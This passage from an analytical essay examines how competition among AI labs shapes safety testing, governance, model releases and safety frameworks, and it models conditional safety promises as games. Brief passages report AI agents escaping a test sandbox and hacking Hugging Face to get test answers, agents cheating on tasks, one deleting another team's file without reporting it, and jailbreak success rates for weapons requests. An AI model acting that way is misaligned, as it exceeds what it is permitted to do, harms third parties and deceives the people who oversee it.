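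OpenAI has never publicly invoked this promise. In April 2026 Anthropic, whose stated purpose is close to OpenAI's, announced a more powerful model called Mythos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI then wrote to some of its investors that its early spending on computing gave it a key advantage over Anthropic. This did not break the promise, because a strong model does not by itself trigger it. But a company that has to reassure investors about its lead would find it hard to announce that a competitor had won.

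Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left out the promise to step aside and wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded from this that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes too far, because OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June and had agreed with California to keep publishing it. In 2018, OpenAI had worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on superintelligence but also praised commercial competition, which "helps prevent a concentration of power".

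### The board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The founders had designed the structure so that directors with no duty to make money for investors could remove the head of the company.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go, and investors considered suing. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

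The board had the legal right to act, but most of a laboratory's value is in its researchers, and a company with ample chips was ready to employ all of them. This competition for talent allowed the staff to block the board's decision. Money may also have motivated employees, who were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The groups that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 said employees had backed Altman for the sake of those shares. OpenAI called the accusation "outrageous" and said nothing supported it. Nobody can prove what motivated 700 people, and many may have been both loyal to Altman and worried about their shares.

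Safety's role in the dismissal is less clear. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review it found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to gentic.news's summary of a New Yorker report, Sutskever had prepared a dossier of evidence before the dismissal. He later changed sides and signed the employees' letter.

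The board tried to remove a popular chief executive, barely explained why, and failed. It might have done better by trying to stop a particular release that its own researchers thought dangerous, because employees would have found it harder to organise their threat to leave.

### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the company from the nonprofit, which would become a charity for health care, education and science. OpenAI said that many investors had turned it down because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. In its letter to California, OpenAI linked the change to competition, noting that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year and Google $75 billion.

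Former employees, charities and labour leaders objected to the plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court. In May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The table is based on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

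| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposed, December 2024 | Adopted, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Controls management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a possible further share |
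| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead has a right to extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain objects that this gives the nonprofit, which is meant to restrain the company, a reason to favour speed.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from the Delaware Department of Justice (2025) set out the regulators' conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board. The Foundation must also notify California 21 days before it consents to a change in the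 company's mission or control.

Investors did gain some influence. By a two-thirds vote, shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, although the Foundation chooses the replacements. The Foundation itself has little independence from the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, found that all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The second of those two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director.

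OpenAI wanted to convert because of competition, but the Foundation kept some power because of two state officials with authority over a charity's assets. They had this authority only because OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and nobody has the same authority over Google or SpaceXAI.

### Musk's lawsuit and the question of control

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking his $38 million for a charity and then turning to making money without his knowledge, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts. He sought up to $150 billion for the nonprofit, the dismantling of the for-profit company and the removal of both men, according to Ruwitch (2026). After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding on May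 18, 2026, and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported.

The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

The documents in the case support a different account of OpenAI's history, in which personal ambition matters at least as much as the market. During the 2017 talks about a for-profit company, Musk wanted to own more than half of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but expected to give it up quickly. In September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the plan offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand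 why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his reasons kept changing. They also admitted that the prospect of getting rich within two or three years had influenced their decisions. Musk ended the talks nine minutes after they sent the email.

Other emails weaken the claim that computing costs alone forced OpenAI to change its legal structure. Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it in November 2015, before OpenAI had bought any large cluster. When the talks collapsed, Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, though Altman was confident only of tens of millions.

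Ambition explains the founders' fight over who would run OpenAI better than it explains why the company needed money. Whoever ran it would have needed billions to match Google's spending. To get the money, Musk wanted to use Tesla, Altman wanted outside investors, and for a time the founders considered selling a digital currency.

But ambition also helps explain why the founders thought they had to match Google. Each believed that the technology would be safer in his own hands, or at least in the hands of people he had chosen. Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", as Desmarais reported. Fear of what a competitor will do with power is hard to separate from wanting that power oneself, and both lead people to build faster.

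### Laboratories founded from distrust

People who lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders tended to start their own laboratories. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and within weeks started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence.

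All of these founders repeated Altman's 2015 reasoning that somebody will build advanced AI, that the people currently ahead cannot be trusted, and that a more careful group should therefore try. Their laboratories added competitors, which in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues raises the risk even if no new money enters the industry. The new laboratories also attracted a great deal of new money. By April 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI.

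These laboratories added different competitive pressures. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, while a laboratory that sells nothing competes mainly for researchers and chips. It is also uncertain whether the founders would have done more good by staying. The Amodeis might have slowed OpenAI from within, or Altman might have overruled them. Anthropic's defenders argue that a careful competitor can lead the others to improve their safety practices.

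However, a group can found a laboratory even if most people in the field think it unwise. Suppose that nine groups of researchers consider it and eight decide that another competitor would make the race worse. The ninth, probably the most confident in its own judgment, can still find investors and begin.

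## Product launches and the time left for testing

The launch of ChatGPT, which set off the present contest over chatbots, may have been a response to a rival. According to a 2023 report in The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders heard in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot and decided to release their own first. Staff had about two weeks to prepare it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days.

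Anthropic did have a chatbot, the first version of Claude, which it had trained that spring, but it had chosen to use it for safety research and not offer it to the public. If The Atlantic's account is right, OpenAI hurried to get ahead of a company that was holding back, much as a hunter in the stag hunt might wrongly doubt the others. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, saying that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed by then.

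### Google and Microsoft respond

Google had developed much of the technology behind ChatGPT, but the launch caught it "flat-footed", in Siegler's words. It had had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, since 2021 but let the public try only narrow demonstrations. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for it.

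That same month The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", though Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said that he had not issued it himself. In January the newspaper described an internal presentation that laid out Google's plans to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews of possible harms. Google responded that it was still testing its AI to make sure it was helpful and safe.

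The two companies then presented their chatbots within three days of each other:

- On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard. Pichai said that selected testers would try it first, and that Google would use their feedback to make its answers meet a high standard of quality and safety.
- On February 7, Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. "The race starts today," said its chief executive, Satya Nadella.
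- On February 8, Google showed Bard at an event in Paris. Reuters pointed out that in Google's own advertisement Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week.

Early users of Bing's chatbot got it to insult and threaten them, and on February 16 The New York Times published a conversation in which it told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called such exchanges "part of the learning process" and said that nobody could have discovered them in a laboratory. The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

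Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bloomberg reported in April that members of Google's review team had concluded that Bard was not ready, and that the executive in charge of AI governance had overruled them. She said that she had passed the analysis on to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

Few episodes isolate the effect of competition as well as Google's response does, because its technology, staff and legal obligations had changed little between November 2022 and January 2023, while a rival had released a popular product. The presentation was also an internal plan, not a public statement. However, Google mainly relaxed precautions against false or offensive answers. Buyers can see those failures, and Alphabet's shareholders sold shares within hours of one, although some may have sold because Google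 seemed to be behind. The episode is weaker evidence about tests for rare and very large harms, which developers had hardly begun to run.

### GPT-4o and the shrinking test period

By 2024 OpenAI had written a procedure for such tests, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to use it. The Washington Post reported that July that, according to three people familiar with the matter, leaders had set a May launch date and members of the safety team felt pressed to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

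OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said they had rehearsed for weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities and agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already been tested. He said a week was enough to complete the work, but the timing had been "squeezed" and "this was just not the best way to do it". Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. They objected that OpenAI had put the launch date ahead of the testing, which would have mattered a great deal if the model had failed.

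OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, one day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before the conference. This gives some reason to suspect that competition influenced the date. But companies also set fixed dates when they have no close competitor, because engineers, marketers and customers need a date to plan around.

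*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models, according to eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

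Both sides may be right. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, and OpenAI released nothing comparable for months before or after it. By 2025 the company was releasing new models every few weeks, many of them refinements of models it had already tested, so a shorter test of each need not mean less testing in total. Automation saves time on questions testers already know to ask, but it helps less with capabilities that someone would notice only in the second month of testing.

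The accounts of eight people are good evidence that testing periods shrank, but the link to competition is largely the reporters' own interpretation. To test that link directly, a researcher would compare many releases and check whether developers shorten testing when a rival has just launched or is about to. Outsiders cannot easily do this, because developers rarely publish the day a model finished training or the day testers first received it. Launch dates alone are a poor substitute. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude, but companies that buy similar chips and use similar methods may finish at about the same time without watching one another.

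### Models that came out before their safety reports

Developers usually describe their tests in a document called a system card or model card. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, nearly three months after the model's launch. More than 100 outside testers had worked on the model from early March to late June, so part of their work came after the public had it. OpenAI explained some of this by saying it had held back certain audio and video features at launch to keep testing them.

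Other companies have since released models without publishing a model card or system card at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before the launch.

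A late report means that outsiders have to take the company's word during the first weeks, when most people start using a model. It does not prove that the tests were late or poor. Competition explains late reports less convincingly than it explains short tests. Writing up finished tests takes a large company little effort, and Google and OpenAI could have had the document ready without delaying their launches. It seems more likely that nobody with the power to delay a launch thought the document was important enough to do so.

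### Large differences in the same market

In two comparisons from 2026, companies selling similar products to the same customers had widely different standards, which suggests that competition alone does not determine how careful developers are.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause, has seven experts grade developers on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. Grades in the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) run from C+ to F. On December 1, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five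 repeats of every variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Developer | Safety Index, July 2026 | Runs in which the agent cheated, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% each |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
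| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Among the other companies in the index, Meta received a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D−, and DeepSeek and France's Mistral each received an F.

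Scores on the index depend on disclosure as well as safety practices, so a secretive company with good safety work would score badly. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Even so, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI does lack one, that is a large difference from Anthropic and OpenAI.

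One version of the race argument is consistent with such gaps. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, weak teams sometimes skimp on precautions, and the three developers with the best grades also make the strongest American models. But this doesn't explain why Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, since both were trying to catch up. The difference must come from something inside each company, such as its leaders' priorities or the size of its safety staff.

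Google's results are even harder to explain by competition. Its worst model cheated nearly eight times as often as its best, although the company faced the same rivals with both. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation and from Google's faster, cheaper line, so age, size or training methods may matter more than market pressure.

Cheating is also a fault that customers notice, so competition may raise standards here. Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against weapons misuse come closer to measuring harm to people who aren't customers, and the newest models differ less on these tests. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%.

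### Models that developers held back

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI launched it on March 14, 2023, after about six months of safety work. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the AI race. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the acceleration, but OpenAI went ahead. By then the model was already in use, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on a version of it. Microsoft had also tested an early version on some users in India in 2022 without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this when The New York Times asked in 2024, then confirmed it. OpenAI's wait therefore achieved less than it might have, because Microsoft had the same model and was in a hurry to challenge Google.

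Anthropic held back the first Claude, and ChatGPT took the lead with the public. In April 2026 Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human help, in some cases for under $50. It had found thousands of flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

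According to Claw Times, OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a limited group of partners that same week. Since February, it had given vetted organisations access to its more permissive models for defensive work. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore both restricting access in this market, but neither was giving up business entirely, since selected partners can pay well and a reputation for building dangerously powerful models is good advertising. Anthropic was also ahead when it withheld Mythos, and a firm with a comfortable lead can delay a release more easily, especially since withholding a product does not slow the research behind it.

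The American government set the timing of the next releases. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess it, and opened it to everyone on July 9. These delays show that a government can hold back two rivals in turn, so that neither loses as much to the other by waiting, but they are little evidence of what either company would have chosen.

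OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it slowed a model's development as well as its release. In July, a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. Its safety policy required stronger safeguards before work could continue as normal. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of such abilities.

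OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many other Astra experiments paused until they met new security rules. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On September 1 it announced that it would limit access to Astra's advanced hacking features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

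A company that cared only about staying ahead would not have accepted those costs while its rivals were free to continue. But OpenAI's own agents had just broken into another company, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, government orders and lost customers. Caution may therefore have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. The complete stop in training also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show how far OpenAI would let itself fall behind for the sake of safety.

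## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

The policy that led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra is a safety framework. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published such frameworks.

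A developer writes its framework before it knows how hard the framework will be to keep, which depends largely on whether its rivals hold back too. Anthropic's original framework made almost no allowance for this, but its current one does, as do those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Anthropic based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much.

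A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, compared with the risk when people had only search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had in mind catastrophes that caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without help, which meant succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.

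Before training such a model, Anthropic had to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals would probably fail to steal them and governments could steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get it to help with a catastrophic attack.

Anthropic built in a safety margin because a model can improve a lot between tests. It tested after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which models became dangerous. If that danger began at 600 units, the tests would give a warning at 100. A model that triggered no warning at 90 would be tested again at 360, well below 600.

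If a model triggered a test before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. It could resume if the test was too cautious, but otherwise had to wait for the safeguards. It committed generally to pausing "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

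In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not treat a danger as acceptable just because other companies' language models already posed it, in order to avoid a race to the bottom. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

In the two-firm games described earlier, this amounts to a promise to pause even if the other side races, which gives the worst result in both tables. Such a promise makes sense if it persuades others to make it too, as Anthropic hoped. Anthropic's promise was also easier to undo than it sounded, because the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and no outsider could enforce it. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the longest interval between tests from three months to six.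 But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its May version, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

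| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Pause training or delay release | Explain in a public Risk Report why going ahead is justified; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Dangers that rivals' models already pose | No excuse | May count, if Anthropic discloses its reasoning and the board and trust approve |
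| Safeguards for more capable models | A list for each level, written before training reaches the level below | Public goals for Anthropic, and a "strong argument" for safety as the industry standard |
| Outside checks | Tests by partners; results published where possible | Outside review of some Risk Reports; a check of procedures about once a year |
| Money for a pause | Finances managed to allow one | No equivalent |

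The new policy still includes some promises that don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. In its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it must also disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that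 case, and it will delay until it can too. Because both promises require evidence about competitors, uncertainty about them is enough to release Anthropic from its 2026 promise to delay, whereas in 2023 uncertainty about a model's danger was a reason to stop.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Second, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND, a research institute, describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

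Rivalry explains only part of this. A company without competitors would have the same trouble with its tests and with state hackers, but it could wait for better tests and better security without losing customers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, stressed competition. He told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the *Competition* page of Frontier Voices, a site that collects AI leaders' public statements.

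Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet, which means Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose. It defends the change by saying that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but that changing the policy openly was more honest.

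Chris Painter of METR, which had advised Anthropic on the policy's first version under the name ARC Evals, said that the company had moved into "triage mode". He warned that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first among developers in July 2026 but urged it to reverse part of the revision. Anthropic supports the critics on one point by saying that the old policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons misuse, because staff had to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on may put less pressure on the company.

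On November 10, 2026, in an amendment to its share registration document, Anthropic said it had met the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Under the February text, this threshold calls for ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development and outside review of a Risk Report, among other measures.

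Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* probably does not oblige the company to delay anything. OpenAI is so close behind or ahead that Anthropic would struggle to produce clear evidence of a significant lead. Anthropic is also unlikely to find that every competitor can make a strong case for safety, since in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described such cases as an "aspirational north star". Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but the July edition (2026) still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors. If those terms still apply, a slowdown has to be voluntary, like the steps Anthropic announced at the end of November.

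### What other frameworks allow

OpenAI had written an explicit clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has two capability levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could open up new routes, and needs them during development as well. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened, and then meet these conditions:

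- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

The conditions are stricter than many summaries suggest, including OpenAI's own statement that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that statement. But being "more protective" than a rival requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Another passage of the framework has OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already create when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage does not require OpenAI to announce anything. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that nothing in the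 document ensures that OpenAI will reduce risks at all.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was stricter than that reading suggests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave Astra the company's first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, and said it required stronger safeguards. However, OpenAI's safety framework had promised an update before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, after finding that Astra might already have reached the Critical level.

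Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes rivals' conduct part of its ordinary test of whether a risk is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few protections are already public. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to comparable models. OpenAI, by contrast, must keep its protections stronger than those of the rival it cites.

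Meta appears to be stricter on this point. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophes that nobody could cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". The baseline is therefore a world without such models, which a rival's careless release does not change. Meta compares each new model with similar ones from other companies, but mainly to predict the new model's risks and choose tests. For its most dangerous category, Meta promises to protect model weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

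In June, shortly before it became SpaceXAI, xAI published a framework in which it expects "significant changes as the capabilities of our models expand" (xAI, 2026). The company reserves such a general right to change its rules that it does not need a rival's release as a reason to loosen them.

Such promises are based on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains how relying on marginal risk could increase total risk. A company can rarely measure a competitor's model or safeguards accurately, so it may wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If two chatbots give dangerous medical advice, the second harms its own users no matter how bad the first is.

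### Three firms and one defector

Suppose firms A, B and C sell similar models, and each can keep strong safeguards or drop them. A firm that drops them takes 3 points of business from each firm that keeps them. It also creates a danger that makes all three firms lose 3 points each.

| Firms that drop safeguards | Result for each firm that drops them | Result for each firm that keeps them |
|---|---|---|
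| None | – | 0 |
| One | 3 | −6 |
| Two | −3 | −12 |
| All three | −9 | – |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. Whatever the others do, a firm gains 3 points by dropping its safeguards, because it wins 6 points of business and bears only 3 points of the added danger itself. If A and B promise to keep their safeguards no matter what, C still gains 3 points by dropping its own.

Now suppose A and B promise to keep their safeguards only as long as everyone does. If C drops its safeguards, A and B drop theirs too, and C ends up with −9 instead of 0. A conditional promise can support cooperation because it removes the advantage C hoped to gain.

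The threat deters C only if A and B would carry it out quickly enough. If these results are monthly, C gains 3 a month until A and B react and loses 9 a month afterwards. Over a one-year planning period, C comes out ahead only if they take more than nine months to react. A and B must therefore be able to see what C has done, and C must know that they can.

The threat fails if C thinks the danger is imaginary. C then expects to gain 6 a month while it is the only one without safeguards and to lose nothing once the others follow, so it drops its safeguards. That releases A and B from their promises, and they drop theirs too. Each then loses 9, but would have lost only 6 if both had kept their safeguards.

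A and B could prevent this by promising to keep their safeguards as long as at least one other firm does. Neither would then drop its safeguards, because the other would follow and both would fall from −6 points to −9. But C could drop its safeguards and keep its 3 points for good, because A and B would no longer respond. A promise to keep safeguards only while both other firms do is therefore better at deterring a rival that weighs the consequences, but it does more damage if a rival cannot be deterred.

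OpenAI's clause resembles the stricter promise, since one careless developer is enough to trigger it, but OpenAI need not lower its standards as far as that developer has. Anthropic promises to match competitors only if every developer with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, so a single such developer without them releases Anthropic from the promise. Developers without a highly capable model do not count. This makes the promise more likely to apply, because the developers with the poorest safety grades have mostly not had the strongest models.

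If every developer copied that clause, each would have promised only to follow the others. Firms with strong safeguards already in place would keep them, but firms without them could wait for one another indefinitely. This is the stag hunt again, and it is why Anthropic asks developers in its policy to invest in "legible" demonstrations of safety that competitors can check.

Honest firms can also weaken their safeguards because they misjudge each other's. Suppose A and B both have safeguards rated 10, and each wants to stay 1 point above the other but underestimates the other's rating by 2. A estimates B's at 8 and lowers its own to 9. B then estimates A's at 7 and lowers its own to 8. A now estimates B's at 6 and drops to 7, and the decline continues although neither intends to be less careful than its rival. OpenAI's requirements to confirm, announce and share information would interrupt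 this decline, if OpenAI followed them. Google's framework attaches no similar requirement to its comparison with other models.

### Which practices have spread

Anthropic's founders expected a careful company to make its rivals more careful, which they call a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks this works. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. In this way, competition for staff can reward caution, although elsewhere it pushes firms to hurry.

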